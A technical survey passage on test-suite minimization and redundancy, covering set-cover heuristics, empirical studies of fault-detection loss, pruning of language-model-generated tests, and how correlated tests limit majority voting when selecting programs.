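Finding the smallest suite that covers every branch the original covers is the set-cover problem. Each test is treated as the set of branches it covers, and the task is to cover all the branches with as few sets as possible. This problem is also NP-hard, so many tools use faster heuristics.

For `postage`, the greedy method, run until no branches are left to cover, keeps three tests if it starts with A and four if it starts with C. The greedy guarantee is about how much a fixed number of tests covers, so it doesn't rule out a surplus test like C.

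Tests A and B run the same branches, so the greedy algorithm ranks them equally. It drops B if it breaks ties by list order, and half the time if it breaks them at random. Without B, no test kills M2, the mutant that moves the surcharge threshold, whether the reduced suite has three tests or four.

The heuristic that Harrold, Gupta and Soffa proposed in 1993 starts with the branches that the fewest tests run:

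1. For each branch, list the tests that run it.
2. If a list contains only one test, keep that test and cross off every branch it runs.
3. Among the branches left, take those with the shortest lists and keep the test that appears on the most of them. If tests tie, compare them on the next longer lists.
4. Cross off the branches that test runs, and repeat step 3 until none are left.

Only D runs branches 8 and 9, and only E runs branch 10, so the heuristic keeps both. D also covers branch 7. Of the remaining branches, branch 6 has the shortest list of tests, containing only A and B. These two also tie on the longer lists for branches 1 to 5, so the heuristic chooses between them arbitrarily. It never keeps C, but it can drop B, as the greedy method can.

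Integer programming finds the true minimum if the solver has enough time. Each test t gets a variable x_t, which is 1 if the test stays and 0 if it goes. The solver minimizes

Σ_t x_t, subject to Σ x_t ≥ 1 over the tests that run branch b, for every b.

A tester can add other criteria, such as running time or known faults, and *MINTS* is a general tool for combining several. In MINTS, an absolute criterion is a condition the suite must meet, while a relative criterion is part of the score the solver optimizes. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Gu and Mesbah, 2024) adopts these terms.

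Gu and Mesbah show how treating fault detection as a relative criterion can fail. A classical model requires full statement coverage and minimizes a score that adds one point per test and subtracts the share of known faults each test detects. In their example, t₂ and t₃ detect the same three faults, and only t₁ detects a fourth. Adding either t₁ or t₃ to t₂ gives full coverage. The solver adds t₃ because the score is then 0.5 instead of 1, so the resulting suite misses the fourth fault. This happens because the model subtracts the same three faults twice, much as a per-test reward counts the same branch twice.

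Making fault detection an absolute criterion prevents this. If the smaller suite for `postage` must also kill every mutant that the original kills, B has to stay, and the solution is B, D and E. But the solver would still delete the test of a parcel with an item weighing exactly 2, since none of the five mutants requires it. The smaller suite could therefore miss faults outside those five that the original would catch.

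### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1998) asked whether a suite's size or its coverage determines how many faults it finds. They reduced the number of tests while holding coverage constant. They used two criteria: block coverage, which counts straight-line stretches of code, and all-uses coverage, which also tracks how values pass from where the program sets a variable to where it uses that variable. For randomly selected test sets, they report little or no reduction in the share of faults found.

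Rothermel and colleagues followed up with an experiment on several programs and suites of various sizes, and came to the opposite conclusion, that minimization can severely reduce fault detection. Both teams planted a single fault in each faulty version of a program, so the number of faults per version can't explain the disagreement.

A simple model shows how both results could be right. Suppose k tests run the same branch, and each has an independent chance f of catching a fault there. The original suite catches the fault with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If minimization keeps only one of the k tests, the probability falls to f.

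| Chance that one test catches the fault | Original suite, k = 2 | Original suite, k = 10 | Original suite, k = 50 | After minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 99% | 10% |

When nearly every test that reaches a fault catches it, minimization lowers the chance of detecting the fault by at most 10 percentage points. When most of those tests miss the fault, the loss is 9 points with two tests and 89 with fifty. A study would therefore find large losses if it combined large suites with hard faults, and small losses otherwise. The suite sizes that Rothermel and colleagues varied and the planted faults are both likely sources of the disagreement. Minimization should also lose less under stricter criteria such as all-uses coverage, because it can delete fewer tests.

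### Losses in later versions of real projects

*Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2018; a different team from CVeDRL's) examined how reduced suites perform as developers change the program, which neither early study had done. It used 1,478 failed builds from 32 Java projects. A build compiles the program and runs its tests. The researchers minimized each project's suite at one or more earlier versions, then checked the logs of later failed builds to see whether the failing tests would still have been in the suite, assuming that developers would keep all tests written after the reduction.

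At first the losses looked small. Minimization by line coverage kept 51.9% of the tests on average, and the reduced suites killed only 2.7% fewer mutants. The later builds gave a different picture:

| Criterion | Method | Builds with a missed fault, if any failure reveals every fault | Builds with a missed fault, if each failure has its own fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Greedy | 26.1% | 52.2% |
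| Line coverage | Harrold, Gupta and Soffa | 22.6% | 48.5% |
| Mutants | Greedy | 13.1% | 36.2% |
| Mutants | Harrold, Gupta and Soffa | 12.1% | 35.5% |

The third column counts only builds in which minimization removed every failing test, so nobody would have seen a failure. The last column also counts builds in which it removed only some of the failing tests. These figures exclude builds in which only new tests failed, because minimization couldn't have removed those tests.

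The true loss from minimization depends on how many failures share a cause. In one build of a Java web framework, nine tests failed and minimization would have removed eight of them. All nine failed because of a change to how the program read its text encoding, and changing one line fixed them all, so the one remaining failure would have been enough to find the fault. For this project, the estimated loss ranges from 1.4% to 50.5% of failed builds, depending on how many failures are assumed to share a cause, even when builds with only new failures count as no loss.

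Even 26.1% is high. Deleting 48% of the tests at random would hide a failed build 48% of the time if one test failed, and about 23% of the time if two did. Minimization by coverage may therefore do little better than random deletion at keeping the tests that later fail. However, some of the recorded failures may come from flaky tests, and missing those would be no loss.

Reducing test suites based on mutants gave better results than reducing them based on line coverage, perhaps partly because it kept more of the tests (61.1%). The choice of algorithm mattered much less. Shi and colleagues compared four and found no statistically significant differences among those that used the same criterion.

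The 2.7% is a share of mutants, while the 26.1% is a share of failed builds. The figures also differ because the mutants come from the version on which the researchers minimized the suite, and the failures come from later versions. Tests that run the same code today may run different code after a change. If `postage` later adds a handling fee for parcels over 10, A and B will no longer run the same branches, and a suite without B will miss the new branch.

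Shi and colleagues found that neither the reduction in suite size nor the loss in coverage or killed mutants predicted well the failures that the reduced suite later missed, so developers can't rely on measurements taken at the time of minimization. Misses in past builds were a better predictor, but still not a reliable one. Most tests, however, never failed in any later build, and someone who knew in advance which tests would fail could have kept about 20% of the suite without missing any failures.

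### How much newer methods lose

Gu and Mesbah built TripRL to minimize suites that are too large for exact solvers. It requires the smaller suite to cover every statement and detect every known fault that the original did. It searches the suites that qualify for a small one whose tests resemble each other as little as possible.

TripRL uses reinforcement learning to select existing tests rather than write new ones. At each step, the reward is the share of statements and faults that the chosen test is the first to cover, minus the share of the suite selected so far. This penalty grows with every test selected, as in *MIST-RL*. On projects that a commercial solver could handle, TripRL's suites were only 2% to 6% larger than the solver's. On the four projects with more than 3,800 tests, the solver ran out of time or memory, while TripRL finished within 47 minutes.

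The smaller suites kept all 423 known faults across ten Java projects, as the method requires. To see what happens with unknown faults, Gu and Mesbah measured the mutation score, which TripRL doesn't use. It fell from 65.7% to 47.5% on average, but the loss varied greatly. Here are five of the projects:

| Project | Tests before | Tests kept | Mutation score before | Mutation score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
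| Lang | 4,087 | 1,654 (40%) | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| Jsoup | 688 | 267 (39%) | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Time | 3,837 | 354 (9%) | 77.8% | 49.1% |
| Closure | 5,870 | 149 (3%) | 48.0% | 21.8% |
| Math | 4,397 | 160 (4%) | 72.8% | 19.6% |

The four projects that kept about a third or more of their tests lost 2 to 5 points, while the six that kept less than a fifth lost 17 to 53 points. This helps explain the small drop in kills that Shi and colleagues saw, since their reduced suites kept about half the tests.

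The coverage data may have made some of the losses worse. Closure is a complete JavaScript compiler, but its data includes only 826 statements. The coverage requirement therefore probably did not apply to most of the program, and TripRL could delete tests for the remaining code without violating it. The preference for dissimilar tests did little to prevent this. When Gu and Mesbah replaced the similarity scores with a constant, the mutation score fell by no more than 2 points on any project.

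Other methods ignore coverage data and compare only the tests themselves, using the kinds of distance described in the previous section. *LTM* (Pan et al., 2023) uses language models to turn each test's source code into an embedding, then runs an evolutionary search for a set of tests that are as different from each other as possible. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that LTM found significantly more faults than earlier methods of this kind and ran faster.

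One of those earlier methods, ATM, compares test code and can discard tests that detect faults. Gu and Mesbah had it choose the same number of tests as TripRL on the six projects it could handle. ATM's suites detected at most 56% of the known faults. TripRL had the list of those faults and ATM didn't, so mutants are a fairer comparison. On the same six projects, TripRL's suites killed 50.4% of the mutants and ATM's killed 47.0%.

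*Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes RTM, which works on tests that engineers write in ordinary language before they are turned into code. The study used 736 tests from an automotive company. Each test checks one of 54 requirements, and together they had detected 220 faults. RTM keeps a fixed share of the tests, including at least one for every requirement, and chooses tests that are as different from each other as it can find.

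| Share of tests kept | Faults kept by RTM | Faults kept by random choice with every requirement covered |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 40% | 78.7% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 98.6% | 96.4% |

At 50%, RTM kept 86.1% of the faults. The first row shows the risk of using a coarse criterion, since one test per requirement gives full requirement coverage but misses about three quarters of the faults that the whole suite found.

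The best similarity measure was one of the simplest. It counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The company's tests follow fixed templates and differ mainly in variable names and values, so these details matter more here than general meaning. The same measure would probably do worse on tests from a language model that often changes names without changing what a test checks.

### Does minimization work better on redundant suites?

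Pan and colleagues define a suite's redundancy as the average number of tests that detect each fault. Their full suite had a redundancy of 11.9, and they assembled smaller suites with redundancy from 4.5 to 11.5 that still detected every fault. With every reduction method they tried, the tests kept from a more redundant suite detected more faults than the same percentage of tests kept from a less redundant one, although the difference faded when they kept 80% or 90% of the tests.

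This fits the earlier point that a fault is more likely to stay detectable after random removal if many tests catch it. But the number of tests that catch each fault varies widely, which the average doesn't show. If exactly 12 tests caught each fault, a random 40% of the suite would still detect 99.8% of the faults. The actual figure was 65.5%, so dozens of tests must catch some faults, while only one or two catch many of the others.

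Suite size may also explain part of the finding. The assembled suites had between 187 and 616 tests, and the more redundant ones were probably larger, because they had to detect the same 220 faults more times. Half of a larger suite contains more tests, which would be expected to catch more faults.

The result seems to contradict the simple model above, in which losses grow with the number of overlapping tests, but the two use different stopping rules. RTM keeps a fixed percentage of tests, so a redundant suite retains several tests for many faults. A method that deletes every test its criterion allows may keep only one test per branch, however many there were before. Redundancy therefore makes it safer to delete half of the tests, but doesn't make it safe to delete every test that looks redundant.

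### Fewer tests for scoring programs

Minimization can also save compute when tests are used to reward a model that writes code. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write programs that generate test inputs for contest problems. It generates an average of 106.6 tests per problem, then cuts them to about 20.

An initial attempt to reduce the suite by coverage missed subtle differences between solutions to contest problems. The method that replaced it prompts models of different sizes to imitate programmers of varying skill and collects wrong or slow solutions. The smaller suite keeps tests that expose these solutions. It also keeps the longest inputs, which catch slow programs; the shortest, which often test boundaries; and a random selection.

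When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators, the share of wrong solutions that the tests detected fell from 95.6% to 94.7%. When ten other models wrote them, it fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points. These losses are small, but the wrong solutions in the evaluation came from the same procedure that guided the selection. If the selection used those same programs, the losses on new mistakes could be larger.

With the reduced suites, the share of wrong solutions that pass rises from 4.4% to 5.3%. This is only 0.9 percentage points, but it means training would reward about a fifth more wrong solutions. In return, each training step needs far fewer test runs. Ye and colleagues sample 256 programs per step, which would take about 27,000 runs with the full suites and 5,000 with the reduced ones if every program runs all its tests.

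Models trained on the reduced suites did slightly better than models trained on the problems' original tests. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.1% of LiveCodeBench problems after training on the reduced suites and 18.7% after training on the original tests. But no model was trained on the full *Themis* suites, so the effect of the reduction on training is unknown.

### Filters that test each new arrival

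An acceptance filter admits a generated test to the suite only if it adds something. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes an early industrial example, TestGen-LLM, which extends human-written test classes. To be accepted, a new test must build, pass every time in repeated runs, and increase coverage.

In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage, so the filter removed most of them. When engineers used the tool at company events for writing tests, it improved 11.5% of the classes it was applied to, and the engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations that had passed the filter.

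Like the marginal reward, a filter compares each test only with earlier ones. If the tests for `postage` arrive in order from A to E, a branch filter rejects only B and keeps C even after D has made it redundant. A mutant filter accepts all five tests, even though B, D and E would be enough. Removing the redundant tests requires a later round of minimization. Unstable coverage can also let a duplicate through, because repeated runs check only whether the test passes, not whether its coverage gain is real.

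Meta has since moved towards using mutants, which are faults deliberately added to code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called ACH. Engineers describe a concern, such as a privacy leak, and a language model creates faults of that kind that the existing tests miss, then the tool generates tests to catch them. From 10,795 Android classes, it produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers again accepted 73% of the tests offered to them, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A filter of this kind would accept B alongside A if one of the faults changed the surcharge threshold.

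### What pruning can't recover

By the time minimization or a filter rejects a test, the model has already written it and the tools have run it. If a model writes twelve tests and three remain, the team saves time on later runs and maintenance but has still used the compute to generate and measure all twelve.

Pruning also can't add tests that the model failed to write. The model in the earlier example writes D and E 20% of the time each. If it samples ten tests independently, at least one of them is missing from about 21% of suites. If training with per-test rewards lowers the probability of each to 1%, that figure rises to 99%. The minimized suite then looks concise, but it tests little besides parcels. A team could keep sampling until D and E turn up, but each would take 100 tests on average.

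The policy doesn't change unless the pruned result is used in its training. Even then, if the program deletes B from A, B, D and E and rewards the branches that remain covered, the reward is again the suite-level one, and including B doesn't reduce it. Deducting half a branch from the reward for each deleted test would penalize the model for including B.

Giving the model one point for each test that survives pruning would reward redundant tests. If the model writes tests C, D, A and E, a greedy method that starts with C keeps all four, so this suite scores higher than A, D and E, which cover the same branches. Fine-tuning on pruned suites needs no reward, but imitating sorted suites worked poorly in the *TestDecision* experiments.

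Using the pruned result in training also teaches the model the pruning criterion's errors. When a branch criterion deletes test B from one suite, a developer can restore it or generate it again. But if every such deletion lowers the reward, the model learns to stop writing B after A, and later suites will lack the test for the surcharge threshold even before pruning.

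## When is a redundant test worth keeping?

Consider one more test of `postage`, called F:

```python
assert postage("parcel", [5, 15]) == 10
```

F runs branches 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and kills only M2, so it is redundant given tests A to E, whether measured by branches or by mutants. A minimization tool would delete it, and it would earn no marginal reward. But F can still help a programmer find a fault, and it can make up for a mistake in another test.

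### Locating a fault

Suppose a programmer has kept only B, D and E, which together kill all five mutants, and then introduces M1, which charges 4 for a light item instead of 3. B fails, while D and E pass. B runs branches 1 to 6, so the fault could be in any of them. Adding F narrows the search to branch 4, which sets the price of a light item, because F passes and runs the other five.

This isn't conclusive, because a test can run faulty code and still pass. If the fault were M2, for example, A would run the faulty comparison and pass. Several overlapping tests make such a coincidence less likely to mislead the programmer, but a copy of B doesn't help, since it fails exactly when B does.

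### Outvoting a wrong test

The expected values in A to F are correct, and anyone can check them against the reference implementation. Without a reference implementation, a model has to work out expected values from a description of the task, and some will be wrong. Such tests can still help choose between candidate programs, and the usual method is to pick the program that passes the most.

Suppose there are two candidates for `postage`. One is correct, and the other charges the surcharge on parcels weighing exactly 20 as well as on heavier ones. B, F and a third test, G (`postage("parcel", [10, 10]) == 10`), all price a parcel weighing exactly 20. The table shows how many tests each candidate passes.

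| Expected values | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 3 | 0 |
| B expects 9 because of an arithmetic slip | 2 | 0 |
| B wrongly includes the surcharge | 2 | 1 |
| B wrongly includes the surcharge and appears three times | 2 | 3 |
| B, F and G all wrongly include the surcharge | 0 | 3 |

If B were the only test, the slip would leave the candidates tied, and the wrong surcharge would select the faulty program. F and G prevent both outcomes, although neither covers a branch or kills a mutant that B misses. Extra copies of B are harmful here because they give its mistake more votes. Using different inputs doesn't help either if the model has misread the surcharge rule, as in the last row.

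Tests are likely to share mistakes when a model writes them from code that is already faulty. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* gives an example from a Java library. A method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, even if they are different types of object. The faulty version returns false in that case, and a model given this version wrote a test expecting false. Further tests written from the same code would probably repeat the mistake.

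### How many votes are 20 tests worth?

A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose each test's vote has variance s², and the errors of any two tests have the same correlation r. The average of n votes then has variance

s² · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of n* independent votes has variance s²/n*. Setting the two equal gives

n* = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

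| Correlation r | 5 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between tests is r = 0.5, 20 tests are worth about 1.9 independent votes, and adding 80 more increases that by less than a tenth of a vote. At r = 0.1, going from 20 to 100 tests adds 2.3 votes. Making the tests less alike can therefore help much more than writing more of them.

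The formula compares variances, so it doesn't fix how often a majority is right. Suppose each test judges a program correctly 70% of the time and r is 0.5. If all the tests share a single verdict on half of the programs and err independently on the rest, a majority of 21 tests is right 84% of the time, about as often as five independent tests. But if the tests' reliability varies from program to program, from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, even an unlimited number of tests may be right only 73% of the time. (This figure assumes that reliability follows a beta distribution.)

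### Choosing programs with 100 tests

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CodeRM-8B, gives the best-known evidence for writing more tests. The researchers had one model write 200 candidate programs for each HumanEval+ problem and another write 100 tests. They picked the candidate that passed the most tests, and resampled the data to estimate the result with fewer tests or candidates.

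More tests consistently improved the choice of program. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was 11% for programs by Llama3-8B and 5% for programs by the larger Llama3-70B. The paper's headline gain of 18.43 percentage points for Llama3-8B instead compares using CodeRM-8B's tests with picking a candidate at random, so it includes the benefit of having any tests at all.

The gains depended on the problem as well as the model. Ma and colleagues divided the problems with at least one correct candidate into five groups by difficulty. Extra tests helped most on the harder problems, because most candidates for easy problems are already correct. They also trained a classifier to predict difficulty and gave harder problems more tests. With the same total budget, this improved results on MBPP+ by only about 0.5%.

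They also compared the verdict of a single test with the combined verdict of 100 on programs by Llama3.1-8B:

| Model that wrote the tests | Tests | Correct verdicts | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 60.02% | 46.13% | 13.66% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100 | 74.21% | 30.55% | 20.44% |
| CodeRM-8B | 1 | 69.64% | 38.55% | 11.17% |
| CodeRM-8B | 100 | 80.46% | 22.71% | 16.48% |
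| Llama3.1-70B | 1 | 73.65% | 34.51% | 11.10% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 100 | 78.30% | 25.97% | 17.19% |

With 100 tests, the majority vote rejects fewer correct programs but accepts more wrong ones, probably because a program can fail some tests and still pass the vote. This protects correct programs from wrong tests, but it can also let through faults that only a few tests catch. For example, a program with a subtle fault might fail a third of the tests. A single random test would reject it a third of the time, but a majority vote would always accept it.

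The errors must also be strongly correlated. If each of CodeRM-8B's tests had an independent 38.55% chance of rejecting a correct program, a simple majority of 100 tests would reject only about 1% of correct programs, but the actual figure was 22.71%.

CodeRM-8B's single tests are less accurate than those of Llama3.1-70B, but its 100 tests together are more accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that CodeRM-8B writes more varied tests. That would fit a lower correlation r, which they didn't measure.

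Later studies also found that adding tests helps, but they differ on how long the gains continue. In *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), ten generated tests identified the best program 79.1% of the time on one benchmark and 71.4% on another, and more tests improved these results. Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of extra CodeRM-8B tests levels off, and *MIST-RL*'s shorter suites were slightly better for choosing programs. None of these experiments used the strongest current models, which may write fewer incorrect tests for the others to outvote.

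### Correlation as a limit on detection

Correlation between tests can also limit how many wrong programs a suite catches, even when every test is valid. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different team from CodeRM's) collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong submissions each. They tested the submissions on random inputs and used a correct solution to compute the expected outputs. As they added tests, the share of wrong programs that failed at least one test rose quickly, then flattened well below 100%.

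They explain the plateau with the formula for n*, where r is now the correlation between detections instead of errors. If one test catches a wrong program with probability p, they estimate that n tests catch it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)),

which approaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r) as n grows. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.2, 20 tests catch 77% of wrong programs, and no number of tests catches more than 83%.

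Ma and colleagues call this an approximation, and it can be far off. Suppose 80% of wrong programs each have a 37.5% chance of failing any given test, while the other 20% never fail. Then p is 0.3 and r is about 0.11, so the formula gives a limit of 96%, but the true limit is 80%. If the other 20% instead fail one test in 1,000, p and r barely change, yet enough tests would catch every program. After 100 tests, the suite would have caught only 82%, so a plateau doesn't prove that the remaining programs can't be caught.

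The advice to write different tests instead of more tests has better support. Ma and colleagues built SAGA, which has a language model write programs that generate test inputs. The model is prompted with correct solutions and with wrong submissions paired with their corrected versions. On AtCoder problems, 50 SAGA tests caught 93.81% of wrong programs, while 100 random tests caught 82.85%. SAGA's tests may also be stronger individually, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation between tests.

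More varied tests didn't necessarily catch more wrong programs. On a smaller set of 270 problems, a simpler prompt raised the number of distinct failure patterns per 100 tests from about 94 to 96, but lowered the share of wrong programs caught from 90.62% to 84.54%.

### Does coverage predict detection at a fixed suite size?

If you delete a test because it adds no coverage, you are assuming that it is also unlikely to find new faults. That assumption is hard to check because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) reports that an early study by Namin and Andrews concluded that size and coverage both matter.

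Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They drew random suites of fixed sizes from the tests of large Java projects and compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes the correlation they found at a fixed size as low to moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

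*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes later studies of tests written by people, which gave mixed results. Kochhar and colleagues studied two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. Across 100 Java projects, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release, though that number also depends on many things besides the tests, such as how many people use the software. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rises markedly only when coverage is already high, which would make a low-coverage suite's gains a poor guide.

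*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* repeated the 2014 analysis with 101,123 tests by 11 language models and added real bugs from 318 Java methods. When the models worked from correct code, tests from models with higher average branch coverage tended to find more bugs. The correlation was about 0.86 with five or ten tests per suite and 0.68 with three, although it rests on only 13 model configurations. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was weak. When the models worked from the faulty code, the correlation was weak both within and between models.

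The weak correlation within each model is the result most relevant to redundancy, but it doesn't settle the question. The study generated one suite per method for each model configuration and version of the code, so the correlation mostly compares suites for different methods. One method's bug may be harder to find than another's, whatever the coverage. To find out how useful F is, a researcher would have to compare suites for the same method with and without tests like F.

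*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) compares subsets of tests for the same task and measures how much of the prompt (the written description of the task) each subset covers. Prompt coverage predicted fault detection more strongly than the number of tests did. In subsets of three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detection by 7 to 9 percentage points. The effect disappeared in larger subsets, which already detected most faults.

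Code coverage also can't show how hard a test works the code it runs. *HARDTESTGEN* illustrates this with a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself on smaller ones:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a % b == 0:
        return b
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

The input (12, 5) runs every line and takes three calls. The input (89, 55) runs the same lines but takes nine, because consecutive Fibonacci numbers are the worst case for this method. The second input is redundant by coverage, but in a harder problem such an input can expose a program that is too slow. The researchers compared *HARDTESTGEN*'s tests with those from SymPrompt, a generator that aims for coverage. None of SymPrompt's tests made a slow program time out, while *HARDTESTGEN*'s caught all 36 in the sample.

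Zero coverage gain is therefore a reason to examine a test, but not enough reason to delete it. Also checking which mutants each test kills wouldn't keep F or the worst-case input for `gcd` in the suite, unless either one was the only test that killed some mutant.

### When running tests is cheap

Whether to delete a doubtful test also depends on how much running time it adds. *HARDTESTGEN* argues that some redundancy is acceptable in tests that reward a model for writing code, because running them takes 5.1 seconds per program, which is negligible compared with the rest of training. Since testing stops at the first failure, a test near the end of the suite runs only on programs that have passed all the earlier ones.

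Deleting 60% of the tests would save roughly three seconds per program if running time were proportional to the number of tests, but it lowered precision by almost 6% in the removal experiment. Each wrong program that passes the remaining tests receives the full reward.

Their training experiment suggests that such mistakes matter. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice on about 5,000 problems, once with their own *HARDTESTGEN* tests and once with tests from an older dataset, TACO. Given ten attempts at each of 105 new problems, the model solved 64.76% after training with the *HARDTESTGEN* tests and 57.14% after training with the TACO tests, a difference of eight problems. The experiment compares test quality, not redundancy, but it shows that a few seconds of testing can be worthwhile.

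This argument is weaker for a suite that developers maintain, since they must also keep F's expected value up to date. A team could store F separately and run it only after another test fails. That would keep most of its usefulness for locating faults without slowing routine runs, but it wouldn't reduce the maintenance.
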